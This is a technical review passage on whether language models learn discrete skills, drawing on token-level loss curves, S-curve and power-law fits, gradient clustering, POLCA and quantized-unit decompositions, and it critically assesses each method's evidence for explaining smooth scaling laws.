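During the slowdown, $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which by itself makes progress 1.5 times slower, and $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself makes it 10 times slower. If all the changes were the same size, a $D$ of 0.5 would mean that 75 percent of tokens improve and 25 percent get worse. At 0.95, the split would be 52.5 to 47.5. This near-cancellation of gains and losses is called zero-sum learning.

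Interference affects the formula in which the aggregate loss is a sum of savings $B_sσ_s$. The savings can still be added if $B_s$ is a net figure, but then $B_s$ no longer measures how much the skill helps on the tokens that use it. Suppose a new skill suddenly saves 2 bits on 1 percent of tokens, but the change in the weights raises the loss by 0.02 bits on every other token. Averaged over the whole text, the gain is 0.02 bits per token and the damage is 0.0198, so the aggregate loss falls by only 0.0002 bits. Interference could therefore hide a large transition even if no other skill is improving at the time.

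The damage may also be temporary, because later training might restore the weights that other tokens depend on. The skill's net saving would then change over time and depend on what else the model has learned, so a single constant $B_s$ couldn't describe it. A token's loss can also rise and fall repeatedly, whereas all-or-nothing skills that never interfered would only lower it in steps.

Cancellation can also occur without competing skills. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" follow the same words equally often. A model that gives each a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 1 bit on each. If it shifts to 60 and 40 percent, the loss on "tea" falls by 0.26 bits and the loss on "coffee" rises by 0.32. This trade-off applies to any model that has learned the right probabilities, whether or not its knowledge consists of separate skills. Small back-and-forth changes in these probabilities would also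 push $D$ towards 1 as real progress slows.

Mircea and colleagues found that $D$ is lower when they compare points further apart in training, so some of the opposing changes reverse or average out over time. They traced most of the cancellation to the gradients of different tokens, which increasingly push the same weights in opposite directions. This does not establish whether the conflict comes from skills or from the unpredictability of text.

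Interference affects larger models less. After the slowdown, doubling the number of training steps lowers the loss by about 0.9 percent in the 14-million-parameter model and 3.6 percent in OLMo-7B. Larger models have more weights on which the gradients of different tokens largely agree, so training has more ways to improve some predictions without worsening others.

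## Token-by-token loss curves in real language models

If a language model learns its skills suddenly and at different times, the loss on individual tokens should also drop suddenly. Researchers test this by saving many versions of a model during training and measuring the loss of each on the same tokens. Results so far differ on whether the loss on a typical token drops once, drops several times or declines gradually.

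### Early measurements on Pythia

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of seven sizes on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest.

In multitask sparse parity, the loss on an input is about 1 bit before the network learns the relevant subtask and about zero afterwards, so a histogram of losses has two peaks. In Pythia, losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the histogram did not have two peaks. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

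A broad spread is also consistent with all-or-nothing skills, because sudden drops could start and end at different losses for different tokens. A model that ignores context might have a loss of 5 bits on a common word and 20 bits on a rare surname, and the loss that remains after learning also varies.

On some individual tokens, the loss dropped between two neighbouring model sizes, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues concluded this from inspecting many curves and didn't give a count. Each model was on average 2.6 times larger than the one before, so a drop between two neighbouring sizes could still be fairly gradual.

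They also warned that the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run per size. Noise can also make a token with a single true drop seem to improve at several sizes. Where the token's true curve is flat, random differences between runs will still make the larger of two neighbouring models look better about half the time. Averaging several runs at each size would reduce both problems.

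Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They acknowledged that, for most tokens, a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than a large number of hidden quanta.

### Curves that repeat across training runs

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, addressed the noise problem for training time, though not for model size. They trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of the training text. They saved 222 versions of the model from each run and recorded the loss on 1 million tokens held out from training.

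The loss on individual tokens often dropped or rose suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs. For a typical token, the curve from a second run was closer to the curve from the first than 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves were. Most of the shape of a token's curve therefore can't be random noise.

The text came from the same mixture throughout training, but its order differed between runs, so a sudden change at the same point in every run can't be due to the particular examples the model has just seen. Chang and colleagues conclude that some learning depends on what the model has already learned. This fits the idea of skills that need several components, although the experiment didn't identify any.

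The increases can occur even as the model improves overall. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions closely matched word frequencies. Later they came closest to the statistics of word pairs, then of sequences of three, four and five words. A model that predicts from word frequencies gives "to" a reasonable probability everywhere. Once it has learned word pairs, it gives "to" a very low probability after "the", so in every run its loss would rise on the rare occasions when "to" does come next.

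Chang and colleagues looked at 269 tokens that were among both the 5 percent with the most forgetting and the 5 percent with the lowest final loss. For 92 percent of these tokens, the loss rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later came back down.

Because of such peaks and dips, they fitted each token's losses with a flexible curve of 25 segments, which can follow several rises and falls, rather than an S-curve. Earlier work had fitted S-curves to averages over all occurrences of a word.

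### Fitting one S-curve to each token

Wang and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to every token. Their study, mostly carried out at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, covers more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They examined three horizontal axes:

| Horizontal axis | Training runs | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
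| Training steps | 1 main run, 2 repeats | 1.5 billion | 300 billion |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

The study therefore reaches 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, but not in the same model. For the second and third axes, Wang and colleagues tuned the training settings at each point and used the best results.

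They describe the loss on token $i$ at point $a$ as

$$\ell_i(a)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)}}\right]$$

where:

- $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss after the transition;
- $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop;
- $\tau_i$ is the learning time, at the middle of the drop;
- $\lambda_i$ is the sharpness of the drop.

Suppose the loss on a token falls from 6 bits to 2, with a learning time of 50,000 steps and a sharpness of 0.001 per step. The loss is 4 bits at step 50,000, and the middle 80 percent of the drop takes about 4,400 steps. The fit also allows a negative $\Delta_i$, which describes a token whose loss rises.

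The rate at which this curve falls forms a bump centred on $\tau_i$, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse. The area under the pulse is $\Delta_i$. They shift all the pulses to a common centre and average them to get a shared pulse $g$. The distribution of learning times is the learning-time spectrum $p(\tau)$. If every token follows the shared pulse, the aggregate loss falls at the rate

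$$L'(a)\approx (p*g)(a)=\int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $L'$ is positive when the loss is falling. For example, if 1 percent of tokens have learning times in each interval of 1,000 steps and each drop averages 2 bits, the aggregate loss falls by 0.02 bits per 1,000 steps.

On all three axes, the spectrum was roughly a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. The rate reconstructed from the spectrum and the shared pulse closely matched the measured rate. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model of only 19 million parameters, on four combinations of training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The reconstruction had an $R^2$ between 0.955 and 0.988, where 1 would be a perfect match.

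The learning times also follow a plausible order. On average, the model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first, and tokens in code last. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens that need only a short context before those that need a long one.

From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude that the aggregate loss follows a power law mainly because of when the model learns each token. They reject the explanations that the power law comes from the overall training process or that the loss on each token itself follows a power law.

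They argue against the first alternative by showing that loss on the same tokens drops at similar times in runs with different random seeds. That rules out random noise as the main cause, but those runs presumably shared a learning-rate schedule and an optimizer, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the training method. They offer examples of individual tokens and the quality of the fits as evidence against the second alternative.

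### A control with known difficulty

Nobody can set the difficulty of each token in natural text in advance, so Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions using addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23. The expressions ranged in length from 1 to 10, and only the final answer counted towards the loss.

When all lengths were equally common, the model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. The loss on each answer stayed near chance and then fell to zero within a limited interval. The average loss was close to a straight line for most of training. This is good evidence that gains on separate predictions can average into a smooth curve that isn't a power law, as the argument from averaging implies.

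In a second version, the frequency of each length was proportional to $1/\text{length}^2$, so expressions of length 10 were a hundred times rarer than those of length 1. The reconstruction still matched the measured loss. However, Wang and colleagues changed the test set in the same way as the training set. The average loss falls earlier on a test with more easy questions, even if the model learns every question at the same time as before. Comparing the two average curves therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

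The control supports the method for cases where individual predictions have one sharp transition. Arithmetic problems with a single correct answer are likely to have such transitions, but they provide little evidence about whether tokens in ordinary text do.

### How much a good reconstruction proves

Much of the agreement between the fitted curves and the aggregate loss would appear even if tokens improved gradually. The average of many accurate fits has to match the average of the original curves, whatever shape the fits take. The averages can also match when individual fits are poor, as long as their errors cancel.

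The shared pulse adds the finding that the size and width of the fitted drops have no strong trend with learning time. Individual drops can still differ a great deal, because if large and small drops are equally common at every stage of training, replacing each one with the average hardly changes the total.

The power-law spectrum, by contrast, almost follows from the other results. If the average drop is the same size throughout training and the pulses are fairly narrow, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the number of tokens being learned. So if the aggregate loss follows a power law, the spectrum must too. Wang and colleagues calculate the learning times from the same curves whose average they want to explain, so the spectrum is the same power law expressed in terms of individual tokens, not an explanation of where it comes from.

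The claim that each token's loss has one localized drop therefore depends on whether a single S-curve fits individual tokens better than other curves do. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the S-curve with multi-step curves or gradual declines.

A single S-curve can fit many other shapes fairly well. With a low $\lambda$, it is nearly a straight line over the measured range. Suppose the loss on a token falls from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0 bits in three sudden steps, with four equally long plateaus. A straight line accounts for 94 percent of the variance in this loss curve. An S-curve can fit it at least as well, but the fit would show one broad transition instead of three sudden ones.

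Even a random curve would often look like a single transition. For a random walk, in which each change is independent of the ones before it, a smooth shift between two levels, shaped like half a cosine wave, accounts for 61 percent of the variance on average ($6/\pi^2$). Real token curves are not random walks, since they repeat across runs, but a moderately good fit would still be weak evidence of a single transition.

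The paper illustrates its fits with 50 more tokens, five from each stage of training, chosen for their clear signal. The drops in their loss look localized. These examples show that such tokens exist throughout training, but not how common they are.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in OLMo-2, an openly available language model, with several amounts of training data. The curves were often noisy and had "no obvious shared parametric form". A substantial fraction of them were well approximated by power laws, which contradicts the claim that tokens do not individually follow power laws. The aggregate power law appeared only when the study averaged over enough tokens.

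Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that softmax and cross-entropy can themselves make loss fall as a power law in training time when the correct prediction is nearly certain. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, which slows progress. The loss on a token could therefore fall gradually even if predicting it takes only one skill.

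Both 2026 token studies conclude that averaging matters, but they differ on what is averaged. A fair test would fit S-curves, staircases and power laws to the losses at some of a model's checkpoints and compare how well each predicts the losses at the remaining checkpoints. Wang and colleagues have released the loss curves of 1 million tokens, so other researchers could run this test.

Mircea and colleagues also found that gains and losses nearly cancel, which complicates the picture. If the cancellation were lasting, the average fitted drop would shrink as training went on, and a shared pulse would overestimate late progress. The close reconstruction suggests that much of the cancellation comes from fluctuations that a single S-curve smooths over. That would also explain why the cancellation is weaker between points further apart in training.

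### Whether later transitions take longer

The shared pulse has the same width at every learning time, whereas in the product model of Nam and colleagues, rarer skills have longer transitions, in proportion to their learning times.

For natural text, Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found very similar pulses in all of them. Their results for different kinds of text are consistent with this. Code has the latest average learning time, but its typical sharpness is 14 percent above the overall median, so its transitions are slightly shorter.

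They also compared the average pulse in each kind of text with the overall average, and found a similarity of at least 0.999 on a scale where 1 means identical shapes. A high score is expected because each pulse comes from a fitted S-curve and so has the same basic form. Two pulses of this form would score about 0.99 even if one were 18 percent wider than the other.

In the arithmetic task with equally common lengths, neither the sharpness nor the size of the drop had a strong trend with learning time. This is compatible with the product model, because if longer expressions take longer to learn because they start weaker, not because they are rarer, their transitions come later but last equally long. The version with skewed frequencies is a better test of the model. Wang and colleagues describe its pulses as similar too, but they don't report sharpness against learning time for that run. Expressions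 of different lengths probably share components, such as multiplication, and so aren't the separate skills that the product model requires.

If the widths in natural text are constant, frequency alone can't explain the learning times. Tokens learned late might need more components, or progress on one skill might slow progress on others, as in the Domino model. However, that model's assumptions are hard to reconcile with power-law frequencies.

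The aggregate loss is no help in deciding whether transitions widen. Suppose the spectrum is proportional to $\tau^{-\beta}$ and each pulse has a width proportional to its learning time. If $h$ is the common shape of the pulses after rescaling, the loss falls at the rate

$$\int \tau^{-\beta}\,\frac{1}{\tau}\,h\!\left(\frac{a}{\tau}\right)d\tau\;\propto\;a^{-\beta}$$

Narrow pulses of constant width give approximately the same power law, so a successful reconstruction is compatible with both. Telling them apart requires measuring the widths on the tokens themselves.

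### Using learning times to choose training data

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the learning times are useful in practice. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated when it learned each of 1 billion candidate tokens. They then ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They restarted training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. Loss on ordinary held-out text fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.

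This shows that the learning times contain information about which text is useful at a given stage. It is weak evidence that tokens are learned in steps, because any good measure of when the loss on a passage falls might work equally well. In a second experiment, they fitted a *power law* to the loss on each passage and repeatedly chose the passages with the largest predicted improvement, which made training about 12 percent faster. This method doesn't need tokens to be learned in steps, though they still could be, because the average loss over a passage's many tokens can follow a power law even if the loss on each token falls in steps.

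In the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues resumed training at three points and moved 10 percent of the sampling probability from expressions learned early to ones whose learning times fell just after the restart. The model reached the same loss 2.3 to 5.6 times faster, with larger gains at later restarts. The extra practice changed when the model learned individual answers more than how it learned them, since their transitions came earlier but the height of their pulses showed no consistent change.

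The model also learned test expressions in a similar order under the uniform and skewed mixtures, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two orders. The order was less reliable for expressions learned late. The comparison covered only the 5,955 of 10,000 test expressions whose transitions fell within the measured range in every run.

The paper lists mostly practical limitations. The analysis needs many tuned runs and frequently saved models, which restricted the range of model families, and the reweighting works on whole passages instead of single tokens. The paper doesn't list the lack of alternative curves, which matters more for the claim about individual tokens.

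### One drop or several

Michaud and colleagues found that loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, while Wang and colleagues describe one dominant transition per token. Part of the difference comes from the method, because fitting a single S-curve to a token's loss can show only one transition.

The horizontal axes also differ. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes on a logarithmic axis. The main analysis by Wang and colleagues follows one model through training, and their formula uses the number of training steps directly. Suppose a token's loss drops by the same amount at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 in a run of 200,000 steps. These drops are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the first two fall within the first 5 percent of the graph, and a single S-curve would mostly describe the last one.

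Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied model size, so the difference between size and training time can't be the whole explanation. The range also matters, because their models covered a 12-fold range in computation per token, while the Pythia models cover about a 340-fold range in parameters. If a token had three transitions spaced evenly across the Pythia range on a logarithmic scale, a 12-fold range would contain only one or two of them.

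Noise could explain some of the remaining disagreement, since it can add false improvements to the Pythia curves, but it can't explain why Chang and colleagues saw repeated peaks and dips on the same tokens in five runs. At least some tokens have more than one large change in loss, and a single S-curve captures only one of those changes. The two accounts are compatible if most tokens have one large change and several smaller ones, but nobody has measured how many tokens follow this pattern.

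The two papers also make different assumptions about how skills combine. Michaud and colleagues explain several improvements on a token by several quanta that each lower its loss. Wang and colleagues assume that the learning time of a token is approximately the latest learning time among the regularities needed to predict it:

$$\tau(x)\approx\max_{r\in\mathcal R(x)}\tau(r)$$

Here $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of regularities that token $x$ depends on. This is the case where every skill is needed, so the token's loss drops only once.

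They use this assumption to explain why the learning times follow a power law. Language has regularities at many levels, from common word pairs to specialised patterns. Each level has more regularities than the one before, but each regularity is used less often. Suppose every level has four times as many regularities as the one before, each used one eighth as often and taking eight times as long to learn. Each level then accounts for half as many predictions as the one before, so the removable loss halves each time training becomes eight times longer, which is a power law with an exponent of 1/3.

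The numbers in this example are illustrative. The paper didn't measure the levels or the regularities behind any token, and it didn't test the assumption about the latest learning time. That assumption can't hold exactly, because partial knowledge can lower the loss on a word such as "Paris". On such tokens, the fitted learning time would mark the largest drop, which might come well before the model has learned the last relevant skill.

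## Attempts to separate the skills inside one prediction

If several skills lower the loss on one token, researchers should be able to measure each skill's contribution. An early attempt put each token in a single group, based on which parts of a language model help predict it. Later methods also use the timing of each token's improvement and allow a token to belong to several groups.

### Clustering tokens by their gradients

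A token's gradient describes how a small change in each weight would change the loss on that token. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients of those predictions should be similar. They scored every pair of tokens by

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{angle between the two gradients}}{\pi}$$

Two gradients that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two perpendicular ones have a similarity of 0.5. A standard algorithm then grouped tokens with similar gradients into clusters.

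They applied this to the smallest Pythia model in their study, using 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability above 90 percent. They chose confident predictions because it makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind a prediction that the model can't make. They also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier three-token sequence, since the method had trouble grouping them.

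Many of the 400 clusters made sense. In one, the model had to continue numerical sequences, with a different number as the answer each time. Most clusters involved a single predicted token, but the model usually predicted it for the same reason throughout the cluster.

The quantization model also predicts the sizes of the clusters. If the $k$-th most common skill is used with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of $-(\alpha+1)$. For Pythia, $\alpha = 0.083$, so the predicted slope is about −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

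The two slopes therefore agree within the uncertainty, but many other slopes would too. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to a loss exponent of 0.24, which means a model must be about 18 times larger to halve its reducible loss, instead of about four thousand times. The method also failed to recover a known slope on multitask sparse parity, where it gave about −1.1 and the true slope was −1.4.

The main problem with applying this clustering to predictions that use many skills is that it puts each token in exactly one cluster. This assumes that each token uses one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". If a model uses both grammar and geography to predict "Paris", the token's gradient mixes the two, and the clustering can't separate them. The clusters also come from a finished model, so they can't show whether it learned anything suddenly.

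*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied the same approach to a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, clustering tokens by the model's internal activity, its gradients or both. It found recognisable behaviours, but describes evaluating such clusters as an open problem.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by how parts of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model respond to small changes in the data. To check these clusters against another method, it compared them with features from sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Of 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature. Several features are usually active on one token, which fits the idea that a single prediction uses many skills, although an active feature doesn't necessarily lower the loss.

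The list of features also depends on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that different random starting weights lead to different sets of features, and that these sets seem to overlap less in larger autoencoders. The features an autoencoder finds can therefore be meaningful without being the only possible set.

Learning curves can also help separate skills. In a toy task with known skills, *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) clustered examples by their losses over ten training runs and recovered the skills with 61 percent accuracy. Clustering by the trained model's internal representations reached only 38 percent.

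### Splitting the loss by direction of weight change

Kangaslahti and colleagues (ICLR 2026) combine learning curves with gradients in a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). They treat the model's weights as a position in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves the model through this space, and POLCA divides the resulting change in each token's loss among a set of directions.

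The method has four steps:

1. At regular points in training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, excluding directions already chosen.
2. For each token and each short interval of training, calculate how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction.
3. Add up these changes over time, which gives each token one curve per direction.
4. For each direction separately, cluster the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

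Step 2 uses the approximation

$$\Delta\ell_x\approx\sum_b \langle b,\nabla\ell_x\rangle\,\langle b,\Delta\theta\rangle$$

where $\Delta\ell_x$ is the change in loss on token $x$, $\nabla\ell_x$ is the token's gradient, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, and $b$ runs over the chosen directions. If the weights move 0.1 units along one direction, and the token's loss falls by 3 bits per unit in that direction, the direction accounts for a drop of 0.3 bits. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, which makes little difference in practice.

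Tokens are clustered separately for each direction, so "Paris" could be in one cluster with other tokens that require grammar to predict and in another with tokens that require geography.

The reason for using directions of high curvature comes from *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), which found that the gradient soon lies mostly within a few such directions and suggested that learning may happen mostly there too. However, *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) found that the training loss stops falling when updates are restricted to the directions of highest curvature, but falls as usual when those directions are excluded.

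Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the very sharpest directions to reflect back-and-forth movement instead of learning, so they discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole of training. For each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose loss rises along it.

### Carrying digits and English grammar

The first test used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Whole-token loss curves were enough to separate the digit positions, because the model learned them at different times, but not to separate digits that involve a carry from digits that don't.

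Kangaslahti and colleagues measured purity, the share of tokens in a cluster that involve a carry. They also counted clusters with a hidden breakthrough, meaning that the curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has flattened out. They repeated the analysis with other choices of direction:

| Curves used for clustering | Purest carry cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
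|---|---|---|
| Whole-token loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change along individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| Loss change along random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

The 51 percent from whole-token loss is barely better than chance, because about 47 percent of tens and hundreds digits in random sums involve a carry. POLCA's purest cluster contained 74 percent of the carries, excluding tokens the clustering algorithm rejected as outliers.

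The second test used a transformer with 40 million parameters, trained on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. The researchers analysed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and discarded four directions because the average loss rose along them. Twenty-two of the other 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, based on the parts of speech of the token and the three tokens before it.

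One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on one cluster rose when the loss on another fell, though the decreases were generally larger. One of these two clusters consisted of noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The other consisted of similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list.

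The curves for some of these clusters drop suddenly while the whole-token loss stays smooth. Clustering by whole-token loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training and found only one simple skill, completing nouns that consist of several tokens.

The evidence from English is weaker than that from addition because nobody knows the correct list of skills for English. The study also doesn't compare the 22 directions with the number that would have a simple description by chance, and it tested alternative directions only on addition. The descriptions cover grammar, so they couldn't identify a cluster of facts about geography even if POLCA had found one.

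### How much depends on the choice of directions

The random directions are the most revealing control. The addition model has about 9.5 million weights, so 50 random directions account on average for only about 0.0005 percent of the change in loss. They still produced a cluster in which 90 percent of tokens were carries. A pure cluster is therefore no evidence that the model learned to carry by moving along the direction that produced it.

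Filtering the tokens might explain some of this purity. Suppose movement along a direction makes the model more likely to predict answers with a carry, but no better at detecting when one is needed. The loss then falls for digits that involve a carry and rises for those that don't. POLCA discards the tokens whose loss rose, so most of the remaining tokens involve carries. The filter removed 47 percent of tokens for an average direction in the addition model and 53 percent in the English model, so it could have a large effect on the clusters.

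The comparison with whole-token loss also favours POLCA because POLCA gets more attempts. Its 97 percent comes from the best cluster in up to 50 separate clusterings, while whole-token loss has only one clustering. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on addition. The random directions had the same number of attempts as POLCA, so the fairer comparison is between POLCA's 97 percent and their 90 percent.

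Hidden breakthroughs depend much more on the directions. To find a breakthrough in a curve $f$, Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the time $t$ that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

with $\Delta$ set to 100 steps. This compares the change in the next 100 steps with the change in the previous 100. When $f$ is a falling loss, the formula as printed finds the place where a drop levels off, which is close to its start only if the drop is sharp.

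The formula doesn't require a curve to bend sharply. Even a gradual curve has a point where it bends most, so a cluster of gradual curves counts as a breakthrough if those points come after step 1,000 on average. The 35.5 percent figure therefore measures only when the curves bend, and readers have to judge from the plots how suddenly they fall.

Random directions gave only 3.1 percent, so splitting the loss does not automatically produce late bends. These bends appear mainly along directions of high curvature, and Kangaslahti and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how they construct the directions. This could mean that high-curvature directions reveal late learning, or that choosing directions from late checkpoints favours curves that change late. Shuffling the checkpoints can't distinguish these possibilities, because the directions still come from the same checkpoints.

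A sharp curve along one direction can also appear when learning is completely gradual. As an example that isn't in the paper, suppose the loss falls at a constant rate while the weights move along a steadily bending half-circle, heading north at first, east at the halfway point and south at the end.

Movement along the east–west axis then accounts for half of the total drop in loss. Of this half, 9 percent comes in the first quarter of training, 82 percent in the middle two quarters and 9 percent in the last quarter. The loss curve for this axis is S-shaped, although nothing sudden happened. Along the north–south axis, the loss drops early and late, with a plateau in between. Measuring along a northeast axis instead would centre the drop a quarter of the way through training.

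Real training paths bend through many more dimensions, and nobody has measured how much of POLCA's result comes from bending. An intervention would be a better test. If the model learned to carry by moving along a particular direction, undoing only that movement in the finished model should make it worse at carrying and leave the rest of its addition mostly intact. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report such a test. They consider the best choice of directions an open question, and note that a single high-curvature direction could represent many concepts at once.

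The addition experiment is good evidence that splitting a token's loss can recover information that can't be seen in the total, but much weaker evidence that the separate parts are discrete skills.

### Quantized units

In September 2026, Minniti and colleagues proposed a method that avoids choosing directions. They define quanta as reusable computations. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, as in the quantization model, and each prediction either needs it or doesn't.

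To find candidate quanta, they first measure how much each part of training helps each prediction. The gradient of a prediction and the average gradient over the training data together determine, approximately, how much a training step lowers the loss on that prediction. This gives a table with a row for every prediction and a column for every interval of training. They make a separate table for each layer of the model and approximate it as

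$$P(e,t)\approx\sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t)$$

where:

- $P(e,t)$ is the improvement on prediction $e$ during interval $t$;
- $a_q(e)$ is 1 if unit $q$ helps with prediction $e$, and 0 otherwise;
- $\rho_q(t)$ is how much unit $q$ helps during interval $t$, and can't be negative.

Suppose prediction A improves by 2 bits early in training, prediction C improves by 1 bit late, and prediction B improves by 2 bits early and 1 bit late. Two units can reproduce this whole table of improvements, one that helps A and B early and one that helps B and C late. Prediction B belongs to both units, whereas gradient clustering would assign it to only one cluster.

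The formula requires each unit to help a prediction fully or not at all, but it allows the help to arrive gradually, since $\rho_q(t)$ can be spread over the whole of training. Any sudden learning found with it is therefore not built into the formula.

The method was tested on a very small transformer, with about 29,000 parameters, that learned to turn numerals such as 346 into words. The model trained on 300 numbers for 5,000 steps. The method adds units one at a time until the next one would explain less than 3 percent of the variation in its layer's table, which gave 13 units. Three of them gained nearly all their strength in the first recorded interval. The other ten gained nearly all of theirs in separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500.

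To test whether these units describe what the transformer does, Minniti and colleagues built a second network out of them, with about a third as many parameters. On an average prediction, 4.7 of the 13 units were active. When the network predicted "forty" in "three hundred forty six", for instance, five were active. The two networks chose the same token 85 percent of the time, but the second wrote the whole number correctly only 46 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the original.

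The units account for only part of the improvement. They explained 45 to 53 percent of the variation in each layer's table. The same number of components without the restrictions, which could help by any amount or make predictions worse, explained 75 to 79 percent. Unrestricted components always fit the data at least as well, but this gap is large. About a fifth of the table, measured by absolute size, comes from cases where training made predictions worse, which these units can't represent.

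The combined curve of the 13 units has a correlation of 0.991 with the improvement in loss on new examples. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the table already measures reductions in loss, and any two curves that rise at similar times are highly correlated.

The number of units also depends on the stopping rule. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 percent gives 22 units instead of 13. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested whether another training run would produce the same units, or whether the method works on natural language.

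They also studied scaling on parity tasks with known skills, arranged in a hierarchy so that more specialised skills were more numerous but each was less common. The theory predicted exponents of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34 for model size in three versions of the task, and the measured exponents were 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. The predictions for the amount of data were less reliable. In the second half of the range they fitted, the loss fell much more slowly than predicted in all three versions.

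Another of their experiments shows why a loss curve alone can't identify the skills behind it. A network learned pairs of functions in which a child function uses the output of a parent function. They reconstructed the loss twice, once treating each function as a separate skill and once assuming that the child's skill requires the parent's. When the child was only 1.1 times as common as the parent, the network always learned the parent first, and both reconstructions gave the same loss curve. When the child was five times as common, the network learned the child first in 73 of 96 cases, and treating the functions as separate skills gave an error of 0.07 bits, compared with 0.14 for the other reconstruction.

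## Explanations of smooth scaling that need no discrete skills

A network might also improve without learning separate skills. It could approximate one smooth function more and more finely, or make gradual progress on many things at once. Theories of this kind also predict power laws, and some are older than the quantization model. The aggregate loss isn't enough to distinguish them from the skill-based explanation, because sudden steps and gradual declines can add up to the same curve.

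### One curve, two decompositions

Suppose a cup of coffee cools from 90 to 20 degrees along a smooth curve. A series of 7,000 sudden drops of 0.01 degrees, each occurring when the coffee passes the corresponding temperature, would match that curve to within 0.01 degrees, even though the coffee's temperature never dropped suddenly.

The same construction works for any loss curve that falls steadily to a floor $E$:

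$$L(a)-E=\int_a^\infty w(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad w(\tau)=-\frac{dL}{d\tau}$$

Here $w(\tau)$ is the density of steps at point $\tau$, and the loss above the floor is the sum of all the steps still to come. For the power law $k\,a^{-\alpha}$, the density is $\alpha k\,\tau^{-\alpha-1}$. This works for every decreasing curve, so finding a set of steps that adds up to the loss is no evidence that the model learns in steps.

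A power law is also an average of gradual declines:

$$t^{-\alpha}=\frac{1}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\int_0^\infty s^{\alpha-1}e^{-st}\,ds$$

Each term $e^{-st}$ declines exponentially, losing the same percentage in every unit of time, at a rate set by $s$. The factor $s^{\alpha-1}$ is its weight in the average. Substituting $u=st$ turns the integral into $t^{-\alpha}\int_0^\infty u^{\alpha-1}e^{-u}\,du$, where the remaining integral is the definition of the constant $\Gamma(\alpha)$.

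The fast declines finish early and leave the slow ones, so overall progress keeps slowing. The curve is a power law if the weights shrink by a constant factor from each tenfold range of rates to the next slower one. With $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, the declines with rates between 0.001 and 0.01 have 32 percent as much weight as those with rates between 0.01 and 0.1.

Averages of exponential declines can fit fewer curve shapes than averages of steps. Each exponential decline is fastest at the start and then slows, so an average of them can't plateau and then fall faster. It can reproduce a power law, but not the bump that appears when induction heads form.

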